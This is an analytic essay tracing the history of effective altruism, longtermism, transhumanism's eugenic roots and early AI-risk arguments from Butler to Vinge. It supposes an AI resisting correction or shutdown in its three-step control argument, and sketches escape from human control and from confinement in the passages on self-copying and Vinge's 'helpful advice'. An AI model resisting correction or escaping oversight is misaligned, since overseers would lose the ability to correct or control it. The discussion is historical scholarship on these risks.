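*Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) describes the movement as a convergence, between 2008 and 2012, of at least four communities that already overlapped: the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, GiveWell and its donors, the utilitarians of Felicifia, and the Oxford group around Ord and MacAskill. Anthis was on Felicifia himself and may give it too much credit, but other early members of the movement describe much the same mixing.

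People came to effective altruism by different routes. *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism* describes someone who first followed GiveWell, then started on LessWrong in early 2010 because of its posts on utilitarianism, and met Beckstead through the site. *Effective altruism*, a page of personal recollections, describes someone who instead first heard of the movement on LessWrong, probably in a post about GiveWell. *The sad decline of effective altruism* is by an early pledger who found Giving What We Can as a Facebook group and regards Singer's 2009 book, *The Life You Can Save*, as the definitive early text.

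By the end of 2010, LessWrong was helping to spread the idea. That December, one of its members ran a contest for the best explanation of efficient charity. Scott Alexander, who would soon become the best-known Rationalist blogger, won it. In *How old is the effective altruism movement?*, Jeff Kaufman, an early effective altruist, counts the contest as one of the first signs of a real movement.

MacAskill's *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* gives the Oxford side of how the name was chosen. Giving What We Can and the careers service 80,000 Hours needed a legal parent organisation so that they could pay staff. On 5 December 2011, seventeen people voted on what to call it (MacAskill's later chapter, *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, gives the date as 3 December). "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly from a list that included "Rational Altruist Community" and "Evidence-based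 Charity Association". The voters included Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead, but not Yudkowsky. They expected the Centre to have no public presence. It became a registered company in February 2012.

But the phrase was older. Yudkowsky had written about how to be "an effective altruist" in 2007, in a post that Kaufman quotes in *A Name for a Movement?* And in January 2003 someone called Anand had created a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had founded to discuss the Singularity. Anand compared giving $1,000 to an AIDS foundation with giving it to something less moving that would do more lasting good, and concluded that the most effectively altruistic thing anyone could do was to work towards the Singularity.

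The SL4 page is the best single piece of evidence for Torres's version. It contains the name, the reasoning and the conclusion about AI, eight years before the vote in Oxford. The resemblance is striking, but no one has so far found evidence that the voters had seen the page. One commenter on MacAskill's history thought it a stretch to call the Oxford name an independent invention, since Ord and others read LessWrong. Yudkowsky replied that he was proud to have used the term once, but that saying he had coined it might give him too much credit. "Effective" and "altruism" are ordinary words, and the voters had arrived at the combination by going through lists of adjectives and nouns.

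GiveWell joined last. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, arguing that donors should not support it. One of his objections was that its researchers had neglected the possibility of an AI that works as a tool, answering questions without acting on its own. *Effective altruism* describes the critique as the most upvoted post the site had ever had. Karnofsky was clearly part of the conversation by then, but unconvinced. He changed his mind over the next few years, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, made AI a priority. The following year it gave OpenAI $30 million.

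Shared offices and events helped connect effective altruists with people worried about AI. Bostrom's institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism shared offices in Oxford, as Torres pointed out at the Truthdig event. In August 2015, effective altruists held a conference at Google's headquarters, where Musk, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed AI on stage. Dylan Matthews, who covered the conference for Vox, worried that talk of AI was crowding out concern for the poor.

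### What the surveys found

Surveys taken just after the groups converged show a large overlap and a good deal of disagreement. In the 2013 survey of LessWrong, Yudkowsky's own site, somewhat more than a quarter of the 1,636 respondents called themselves effective altruists. Asked which disaster was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100, about 23% chose an engineered pandemic and only 14% chose unfriendly AI.

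The first large survey of effective altruists, in 2014, drew 813 people who identified with the movement. More of them had first heard of it through LessWrong than through any other source. This supports Torres, but the survey was also circulated on LessWrong and probably overrepresented its readers. Poverty was nonetheless the respondents' most popular cause. It ranked first again in the 2017 survey of 1,845 people, where about 41% of those who answered the question named global poverty as the top priority and about 16% named AI. Later surveys showed AI gaining support, especially among the most involved members. Respondents to all these surveys selected themselves, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap between the most involved members and the rest is more reliable, and it fits Gleiberman's account.

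### A merger

The relationship between effective altruism and Rationalism is best described as a merger. GiveWell and the pledge would almost certainly have existed without LessWrong, but by about 2013 the two groups shared members, donors, conferences and a name, which made them more than allies. GiveWell, though, behaved more like an ally until Karnofsky came to share the concern about AI. That concern does descend from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, while the merged movement's support for malaria nets comes from Singer and the economics of public health.

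The First Monday paper handles this better than the magazine article. According to Globaia's summary, it describes effective altruism as starting in Oxford with a focus on poverty and turning to the far future when its members' calculations changed. That account dates the turn too late but gets the starting point right. Gebru and Torres are also right that the same people kept appearing in several movements, and that by the time effective altruism had serious money to spend on AI, it had taken up ideas first developed by transhumanists. But they are wrong to treat the movement as one more offshoot of transhumanism, because half of it had separate origins and joined later.

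### Two ancestors of longtermism

Torres writes in the Truthdig article that in the early 2010s "a bunch of EAs realized" humanity could last another billion years on Earth, and at least 10⁴⁰ years if it spread into space. The idea that humanity could last another billion years on Earth was almost thirty years old by then.

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher who later helped supervise Ord's doctorate, ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. The Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the survivors of the first war could still have nearly all of history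 ahead of them.

Parfit's argument belongs to population ethics, a field that did not steer people toward any one view of the future. In the same book, Parfit shows that if we simply add up happiness, we must prefer an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller one that flourishes. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion and spent much of his life looking for a way to avoid it.

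Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) starts from space. He takes the local supercluster of galaxies to hold about 10¹³ stars and supposes that each could support 10¹⁰ people. That makes 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for about a century, then every century's delay in settling the supercluster loses 10²³ possible lives, or roughly 10¹⁴ a second by his rounding. Digital minds raise the total. A civilisation that used all the energy of a star might perform 10⁴² computations a second, and a human brain might need 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. (The figure of 10⁵⁸ that Torres quotes comes from a later and larger estimate.)

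Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour haste. Suppose a settled future would last *T* years and be worth *V* a year. A delay of *d* years loses *dV* of value, while raising the chance of reaching that future by Δ*p* gains Δ*p* × *TV*. The loss equals the gain when *d* = Δ*p* × *T*. If *T* is a billion years and Δ*p* is one percentage point, a utilitarian should accept a delay of up to ten million years to make extinction that much less likely.

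*V* no longer appears in the calculation, so the case for safety over speed is the same whether the future holds 10³⁸ digital minds or a few billion farmers, provided it is long. Population size matters only when we compare preventing extinction with a present cause such as malaria, and even Parfit's Earth-bound future is large enough to favor preventing extinction. If ten billion people were alive at any time, each living for a century, there would be 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10¹¹ lives in expectation, more than ten times the number of people now alive.

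So the argument in "Astronomical Waste" doesn't need its transhumanist parts. It depends on three ethical premises: that it is good to create happy people as well as to make people happy, that a life counts the same whenever it is lived, and that we should multiply small probabilities by large stakes. Critics have good reasons to doubt each premise, especially the third, but none of the premises came from the Extropians. Longtermists took their arguments from both men, but Bostrom mattered more historically because he tied the argument to a research programme and hired people to work on it.

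### Whether AI risk concern needs longtermism

Torres calls longtermism "a major reason" for the alarm about AGI, because longtermists would mourn the trillions of people never born more than the eight billion killed. That fairly describes some longtermists. But longtermism is a view about what matters, and it can't change how likely a machine is to kill people. "Astronomical Waste" would equally support work on asteroids if they were the bigger threat.

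If we care only about people now alive and put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next few decades at 1%, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, about as many as malaria would cause in 130 years at its present rate. That is plenty to justify concern. It doesn't yet settle where a donor should give, because nobody has measured the effect of AI safety grants, whereas trials have measured the effect of bed nets. Somebody with Singer's ethics and GiveWell's standards of evidence could therefore accept the 1% estimate and still choose to fund bed nets.

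Governments face an easier choice, since they routinely pay to reduce risks to their own citizens. Carl Shulman, an early effective altruist, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. In a country of 340 million people, cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point prevents 340,000 deaths in expectation, which is worth $3.4 trillion. The weak point is again whether anyone knows how to achieve that reduction.

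Longtermism changes how much people should give up for safety. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end disease and ageing, as its keenest supporters hope. About 60 million people die each year, so delaying it by a year could mean up to 60 million more deaths. If only people alive today count, the delay is worth it when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). Bostrom's calculation assumes a billion years are at stake, so a reduction of one in a billion is enough. He noted in 2003 that someone who counted only existing people would have to care about speed as well as safety.

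Two people can therefore agree exactly on how dangerous AI is and disagree about whether to stop building it. But this disagreement disappears at the levels of risk Yudkowsky expects, because someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone alive doesn't need to consider future people to want to stop.

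## The link to eugenics

Gebru and Torres trace the AI companies back to eugenics through transhumanism. Their account holds only if transhumanism began among eugenicists, the organised transhumanist movement of the late 1980s inherited something from them, and eugenic attitudes lasted into the movements that followed. The evidence is weakest for the second of these claims.

### Huxley's religion of the future

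On 11 February 1951 Julian Huxley wrote himself a note about "transhuman", a word he had found in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*. "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" he asked. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) reports no earlier use of the word by Huxley. He tried it publicly that April in a lecture in Washington, and brought it to a much larger audience in 1957 with the opening essay of his collection *New Bottles for New Wine*. There he wrote that the human species could transcend itself as a whole if it wished, and that it would be on the threshold of a new kind of existence once enough people believed this.

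Torres has traced the idea back further, to Huxley's *Religion Without Revelation* of 1927. Writers often misdate the word to that year. Huxley published a revised edition of the book in 1957, the same year as the essay, and Dunér thinks later writers mixed the two up. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) also gives 1951 and rejects 1927. Bostrom dated the word to 1927 in his 2005 history of transhumanism, although the movement's FAQ had given 1957 two years earlier. Torres also misdates Huxley's best-known lines to 1950 in the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*.

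Dating the idea to 1927 is defensible. Huxley had been working on a scientific substitute for religion since the 1910s. He called it "scientific humanism" and later "evolutionary humanism", and in the 1951 note he explained that "trans-" replaced "evolutionary". Others had used the new word before him. The French engineer Jean Coutrot wrote of *transhumanisme* in 1937, though he meant a union of different humanisms and had no interest in evolution, and the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall used the English word in 1940.

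Huxley's eugenics is equally well documented, and Gebru and Torres could make more of it than they do. Critics usually cite his presidency of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia says he developed transhumanism while he was president, but he had coined the word eight years before taking office. His record from the 1920s and 1930s is better evidence. He supported segregating and sterilising people whom doctors then called feebleminded. In 1930 he joined a Eugenics Society committee that wanted to legalise sterilisation, and a year later he and H. G. Wells wrote that people they considered unteachable could be "bribed or otherwise persuaded" to accept it. In 1936 he predicted that eugenics would become part of "the religion of the future", a phrase he used for transhumanism fifteen years later.

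He was also an early critic of racism among eugenicists. In the 1930s he argued that most supposed racial traits were really national and cultural, and that poor diet explained why working-class people were shorter. But Dunér shows that he wanted better food and schools for everyone partly so that eugenics could work properly. He reasoned that once everyone had the same environment, the remaining differences would be genetic, and a scientific programme could begin.

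Two other British scientists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, belong in this history. Haldane's *Daedalus* (1924) imagines a future in which most children grow in artificial wombs, which he called "ectogenesis", and only a few selected people become parents. His fictional narrator says that without ectogenesis civilisation would have collapsed, because the less desirable part of the population was having more children. Haldane later attacked the class prejudice in much eugenic writing.

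Bernal, a crystallographer, thought eugenics too modest. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) he wrote that it might bring out the best in the existing species but would not alter it. He wanted to go further, and described human brains living on in mechanical bodies and people settling in space. This was the step beyond the best possible human that Torres described at the Truthdig event. However, Bernal did not propose to take that step through breeding, and his book resembles modern ideas about uploading minds far more than anything Huxley wrote does.

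So transhumanism, in its British form, did begin among eugenicists. For Huxley, at least, the two were parts of one project.

### What the Extropians took from Huxley

Huxley died in 1975, thirteen years before the first issue of *Extropy*. Anything Max More and his friends got from him probably came through books, and Dunér has traced the word "transhumanism" through several of them.

In his 1965 book *Cyborg*, the science writer D. S. Halacy recommended Huxley's "transhuman" as a name for a superior being that knew its own potential. The psychologist Abraham Maslow wrote in a 1967 letter that he had found Huxley's term useful. Books by both men appear on the reading lists of Fereidoun Esfandiary, a futurist who taught in New York and later changed his name to FM-2030. He began using "transhuman" in the late 1960s and said he must have come up with it while teaching. Robert Ettinger, who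 founded the cryonics movement, wrote about "transhumanity" in 1972 and could not remember where he had first come across the word. Max More reviewed FM-2030's book *Are You a Transhuman?* in *Extropy* and then, in 1990, published his own definition of transhumanism. In the wording he quoted in 1998, it covers any philosophy that seeks "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form.

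More has said that his circle coined "transhumanism" independently and that Huxley's use of it came to light only years later. But in 1991 his own magazine, *Extropy*, printed a list of futuristic words that credited "transhuman" to Huxley and "transhumanism" to More. Huxley had in fact coined "transhumanism" and borrowed "transhuman". A 1993 version of the list left him out. More may well have known Huxley only for "transhuman". In 1990 he had recommended Albert Rosenfeld's *Prolongevity II* to readers, and its mention of Huxley's "trans-humans" would explain the credit to Huxley. Dunér accepts that More could have coined "transhumanism" independently.

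Haldane's and Bernal's ideas reached the Extropians in a similar way. The 1991 list included "ectogenesis" but not Haldane's name, and More had also recommended a book in which the physicist Freeman Dyson acknowledges the influence of both men.

If the Extropians had consciously taken up Huxley's project, they would probably have read him. But as late as April, Quinn asked the Extropians' mailing list in *The first transhumanist* (1998) whether anyone knew Huxley's writing. Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer, replied that Huxley was an important thinker whose ideas about culture people had lately neglected.

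Bostrom was writing the *Transhumanist FAQ* at the time and had to decide how much credit Huxley deserved. Natasha Vita-More, an Extropian who is married to More, wanted the FAQ to distinguish Huxley's idea from More's, and pointed out that Huxley had written of "man remaining man". Bostrom agreed in February 1999 that Huxley had used the word "transhumanism" for "a different (though related) concept" and that More had first defined the modern one. That probably overstates the difference. Huxley also speculated about superhumans, and the new kind of existence he imagined would differ from ours as much as ours differs from that of Peking man, a *Homo erectus*.

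Bostrom's 2005 history gave Huxley, Haldane and Bernal a prominent place among the movement's forerunners. Gebru and Torres can fairly point out that a leading transhumanist made this connection himself. But the movement was seventeen years old by then, and people often name their forerunners in retrospect. His history shows that transhumanists saw a resemblance between themselves and these men, and it is much weaker evidence of what had shaped them in 1988.

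The Extropians inherited the belief that human beings should take charge of their own evolution, but not the policies of eugenics. Ettinger complained that believers in eugenics had expected change to take generations, whereas genetic engineering would improve people already alive. Max More rejected central planning of any kind. Dunér concludes that Huxley helped to make this way of thinking seem natural, but that the wider trends might have been the same if he had never coined the word "transhumanism".

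### Bostrom's email

Gebru and Torres argue in their paper's abstract that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism are among the eugenicists' attitudes that survive in the pursuit of AGI. The most notorious evidence is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student in London.

He wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how he expected most people to hear it. He was writing about bluntness, and he thought the list would appreciate provocative phrasing that might put outsiders off.

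Torres came across the email in 2022 and asked Sandberg whether it was genuine. In January 2023, before Torres had published anything about it, Bostrom posted an apology. He repudiated the email and called his use of the slur repulsive. He wrote that whether genes play any part in differences between groups was not his area of expertise and that he would leave the question to others. He also said that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. Oxford investigated and, according to a later post by Bostrom, concluded that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

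Torres fairly objects that Bostrom disowned the email without saying that its central factual claim was false. Torres also finds it hard to avoid concluding that Bostrom still believes the claim. That doesn't follow, because someone who declines to answer a question may not know the answer.

Bostrom expected the list's readers to approve of his email, which is some evidence of their views. Torres found another member of the list who wanted to separate the white and black races, and a 1997 pamphlet in which the MIT Extropians told new students that women and minorities at MIT were on average less intelligent than other students. Some members of the list objected to such remarks, including Bostrom's. A few messages out of many thousands can't show how common these views were, but they do show that people could express them and stay on the list.

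### The dysgenics passage

Eugenicists used "dysgenic", the opposite of "eugenic", for anything that lowered the quality of the human stock. Under the heading "dysgenic pressures" in his 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom writes that intellectual achievement and fertility seem to be negatively correlated in some places, so over a long period we might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species. Truthdig quotes these lines, and Torres suggests a racial subtext, because white people were having fewer children than other groups at the time.

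Bostrom raised the danger in order to set it aside, but the quotation stops before he does so. He goes on to say that IQ scores had in fact risen dramatically over the previous century, although he wasn't sure what the rise meant. He adds that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose traits connected with intelligence, and that natural evolution is so slow that other developments would make the problem moot.

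The rest of the passage doesn't clear him altogether. The British Eugenics Society had spent much of the 1920s and 1930s discussing the same fear, which Haldane gave to his narrator. Bostrom kept the eugenicists' word for it, and part of his answer was a new form of genetic selection. He and Sandberg repeated the point about IQ and fertility in a later book chapter, citing papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores of different races. Scott Alexander has also written that dysgenics is real, though probably too slow to be "apocalyptic". So the worry persists in a weak form among leading figures.

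The paper's paragraph on fertility has no connection with its argument about AI. Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator appears under a different heading, and deleting the fertility paragraph would leave that example unchanged.

### Choosing embryos and scoring people

Bostrom returned to genetic selection in 2014, in a paper with Carl Shulman on choosing embryos for intelligence. Parents who go through IVF often have several embryos. If a genetic test could predict all the inherited differences in intelligence among them, and these differences had a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the child's expected IQ by about 11.5 points. This is because the best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5. If scientists could also grow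 eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, they could repeat the process without waiting for each generation to grow up. Torres quotes the paper's upper figure for ten rounds, a gain of 130 points.

Real tests are much weaker. The geneticist Shai Carmi and his colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing among ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points with the predictors then available. Companies have still begun to sell predictions of intelligence to parents, and the debate over whether they should is no longer confined to philosophers. Supporters say that parents already screen embryos for disease. Opponents answer that a low score is not a disease, that the tests work less well for people without European ancestry, and that a society which selects against disability will treat disabled people worse.

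Gebru and Torres's genealogy traces concern about AI back to eugenics, but some people are especially keen on making humans more intelligent because they fear AI. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued in recent years that people should stop building more powerful AI and instead enhance some human adults, so that somebody might become clever enough to solve the alignment problem.

The report about an effective altruist scoring system comes from a 2023 Vox article by Carla Zoe Cremer, a former member of the movement. According to Globaia, she described a measure called PELTIV, for "potential expected long-term instrumental value", which the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested on people. Points for IQ began at 120, and someone with an IQ of 100, the average, would have lost points. Work on AI scored highest, while work on poverty or climate change scored low.

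This is one critic's description of a trial, so it doesn't establish how much the scores affected anybody. If it is accurate, the scheme was snobbish and probably bad at finding useful people. But eugenics concerns who has children, and PELTIV was a scorecard for deciding whom an organisation should cultivate. It is better evidence for Gebru and Torres's complaint that the movement is obsessed with intelligence than for a link to eugenics.

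There is evidence on the other side too. James Hughes's Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published *The Specter of Eugenics*, which attacks attempts to link race, IQ and immigration. It compares the political scientist Jason Richwine's ranking of groups with the psychologist Lewis Terman's from 1922, and criticizes the field for having hardly advanced.

### Does free choice make the difference?

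Transhumanists usually answer the charge of eugenics by pointing to consent. On this view, the great wrong of the old eugenics was that the state decided who could reproduce, as when California sterilised some 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ condemns that coercion and also rejects the old movement's assumptions about race and class. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Nicholas Agar called the alternative, in which parents decide, "liberal eugenics".

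One reply is that the old eugenicists often said the same. Huxley complained in 1926 that it was a travesty to associate eugenics with "eugenic policemen", and insisted that sterilisation should be voluntary. Parliament never legalised it, so British eugenicists relied mostly on persuasion. Bostrom's suggestion in 2003 that some people might find an enhanced child easier to love also has a precedent. The eugenicist Herbert Brewer wrote in 1935 that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child they had deliberately chosen.

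Consent still separates most of these cases. Huxley and Wells proposed to bribe people whom experts had already judged unfit, and no expert has passed judgement on a couple choosing among their own embryos. Torres's side has a stronger reply, that free choices can together produce an outcome nobody chose. If most parents who can afford it select for the same traits, others will feel they must do the same, and children whose parents didn't will be worse off. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in 2001 that a person whose parents designed them may also no longer feel like the author of their own life.

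These are serious objections to genetic selection, and they apply to anyone who practises it. Doctors in the United States made at least 20,000 prenatal diagnoses of genetic disorders a year in the late 1970s, according to figures Dunér cites, and most of those parents had surely never heard of transhumanism. If "eugenics" includes every free choice about a child's genes, then transhumanists who defend such choices are eugenicists, as Torres says, but so are many ordinary parents and doctors. If the word requires compulsion or a plan for the population, most people in all these groups are not eugenicists. Torres's classification is correct under the broad definition, but most of its persuasive force comes from the narrow one.

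### Where the idea of intelligence comes from

The argument that AI could escape human control has roughly three steps. Developers may build systems that are better than people at reaching real-world goals, even against human opposition. They may fail to give those systems the goals they intended. A system with the wrong goals would then have reason to resist correction, because it can't reach most goals if someone switches it off or replaces those goals.

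None of this involves heredity, reproduction or the worth of different groups. Any link to eugenics would come through the idea of intelligence that people use to describe such systems, which eugenicists did much to shape. Early in the twentieth century, they used the first intelligence tests to oppress poor people and ethnic minorities, as *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019) describes.

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave makes the best case that this history matters for AI. He starts from the use of intelligence to justify the rule of men over women and of Europeans over the people they colonised. He then suggests several ways this legacy may be distorting the debate about AI, two of which concern the fear of it. People who associate intelligence with the professional class may worry about the wrong things, and people who have learned to equate intelligence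 with dominance may expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them.

Some of the language researchers use to discuss AGI also descends from IQ testing. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence, many of them by psychologists, and looked for what they had in common. In 2023 Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics had signed in 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, Charles Murray and Richard Herrnstein's book on IQ and class. The statement also defended IQ tests and discussed differences between racial groups.

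Legg and Hutter's result is useful for finding out whether the argument depends on that descent. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they express it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment in which it can earn rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and nobody can calculate it exactly. The definition makes no reference to human beings, test scores or genes, and an agent of any kind could in principle have a value.

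A critic could rightly object that the formula keeps the most disputed feature of IQ, which is that one number ranks everybody, but the argument about control doesn't need the number. We can restate it as a list of separate abilities, such as planning, persuading people, writing software and breaking into computers, and ask whether a system has enough of them to get round the people in charge. Researchers can test each ability directly. A system that could outplan its operators and copy itself to other machines would be equally hard to control whether IQ measures nothing or every claim in *The Bell Curve* is true.

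Researchers also have different ideas of what they are building. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating the concept as more uniform than it is. A developer who defines AGI as "able to do most jobs" has taken little from the psychologists.

Forecasts of how fast AI will improve depend more on treating intelligence as a single scale. If intelligence is one quantity, a machine that gets better at programming gets better at everything, and it might go from harmless to uncontrollable very quickly. If it is a collection of loosely related skills, progress could be uneven, and people might have more warning. Yudkowsky has illustrated the fast scenario with a line that places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein in order. The line does rank people by intelligence, as the eugenicists did. But Yudkowsky's point is that the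 village idiot and Einstein are so close together that an AI could pass both before anyone noticed, whereas the eugenicists' case depended on an enormous distance between them.

Cave's point about dominance is harder to answer, because clever people don't run the world. Physicists, for example, take orders from politicians who know far less physics. Anyone who assumes that a superintelligence would take over simply because it was cleverer makes the mistake he describes. The better versions of the argument also rely on abilities that no human genius has had, such as working thousands of times faster than a person or running as a million copies that share one goal. Whether future systems will have these advantages, and whether people will give them enough access to use them, is a question about computers and institutions.

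## AI risk arguments before and outside the seven movements

The case for AI risk combines several claims, some much older than others. Seth Lazar complained to Religion News Service that TESCREAL ignores other strands in the history of AI. How much this matters depends on who first stated each claim clearly, whether that person had ties to the seven movements, and how the claim reached later writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

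### Machines may take control

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, published a letter in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". He had recently read *On the Origin of Species*, and in the letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, he argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that humans would end up as the inferior race, and that man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

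Butler at first expected this to be comfortable, because machines would need people to feed, repair and breed them, and so would look after us as we look after sheep. But he saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and he pointed out that machines were already making other machines. He ended the letter by demanding that people destroy every machine at once, adding that if people couldn't do this, they were already slaves.

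The letter is partly a joke, but other writers took up the idea. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), Taylor and Dorin trace it through George Eliot's work, the play in which Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", and American pulp magazines. A takeover by intelligent machines is the most prominent theme they find. One of the writers they discuss, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, does belong to the prehistory of transhumanism, but he was among the least worried. He thought people would keep artificial life as a servant and not let it evolve freely outside experiments.

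Alan Turing brought the idea into computer science. In a 1951 talk he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers" and that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC broadcast that May he said that even if "turning off the power at strategic moments" worked, we would feel greatly humbled. He thought the danger was remote, but likely to arrive within a thousand years if it came at all.

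Readers disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. An essay from Oxford University Press (2018) reads the remarks as satire on dystopian predictions, citing his reference to the satirist Butler. In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot also finds mockery in them, though with a serious edge. The remarks are certainly ironic, since Turing compared the danger to being overtaken by pigs and rats. But he seems to have been mocking people who found the prospect unbearable, and he had seriously defended the possibility of intelligent machines for years. The remarks show that the claim was circulating by 1951, but they are poor evidence that Turing himself was afraid.

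Some of Turing's opponents worried about the dangers of thinking machines. In 1949 a Benedictine monk, Illtyd Trethowan, wrote to The Times urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He mentioned the need to guard against hostile machines, as the people in *Erewhon* had. A year later, Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" listed, among the objections to thinking machines, the feeling that the consequences would be too dreadful, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection.

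### The purpose we put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago, which the journal Science published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by disputing the belief that a machine can do only what its maker put into it and so must always stay under its maker's control. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice.

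Wiener argued that machines act much faster than people, so by the time we understand what a machine is doing, it may have finished. He also argued that we are bad at saying what we want. If we can't step in once the machine has started, he wrote, we had better be sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

He gave two examples. In one, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the other, a learning machine trains for nuclear war by playing war games, because nobody could survive enough real wars to teach it. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything else, including "national survival".

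Wiener also saw that the problem gets harder as machines get better. He compared the machine to a slave whose master wants him to be both clever and completely obedient, and thought nobody could have both in full. This is close to the modern worry that a capable system might resist correction, although Wiener did not explain why it would.

Wiener had no connection with any of the seven movements and died in 1964, when Max More was a baby. His warning directly reached at least one important later writer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who quotes it in *Human Compatible* (2019). It is harder to say whether Yudkowsky and Bostrom got anything from it. They used the same kind of story, in which a machine carries out an instruction too literally. But Wiener himself traced that story to the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, so they could have picked it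 up without reading him.

### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing at Bletchley Park. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

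Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on whether each improvement comes more easily than the last. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later design takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. If each design instead takes 10% longer than the last, because the easy improvements come first, the machines keep getting better but there is no explosion. Good's argument gives no reason to expect the first case rather than the second, and the 2008 dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky was largely about which to expect.

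Good's paper began, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the film-maker James Barrat connects this hope with Good's war work, in which machines had helped to defeat a mortal enemy. The technical inspiration came in 1960, when IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network. He came to think that such networks were as likely as programming to produce an intelligent machine.

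Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 autobiographical note written for an award, he said he now suspected that "survival" in that sentence should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would stop us from preventing a machine takeover, and that people were lemmings. Barrat found the note among papers that Good's assistant had kept.

Good therefore went from hope to fear, as Torres says the movements did and as Yudkowsky did a few years later. But Good started before there was an organised transhumanist movement, and he said that rivalry between countries had changed his mind. His case suggests that anyone who takes the idea of superhuman machines seriously for long enough may go from hope to fear, even without belonging to a movement.

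The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took the idea from Good and drew darker conclusions from it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's definition at length and complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed humanity's physical extinction as one possible result and thought there might be worse ones.

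Vinge's own contribution was an argument against Eric Drexler's suggestion that people could confine a superhuman mind and use its results safely. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Half a minute for the masters would be about a year for the prisoner, who would sooner or later think of some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He argued that building strict rules into the machine would not work either, because they would make it less able, and competition would favour machines without them.

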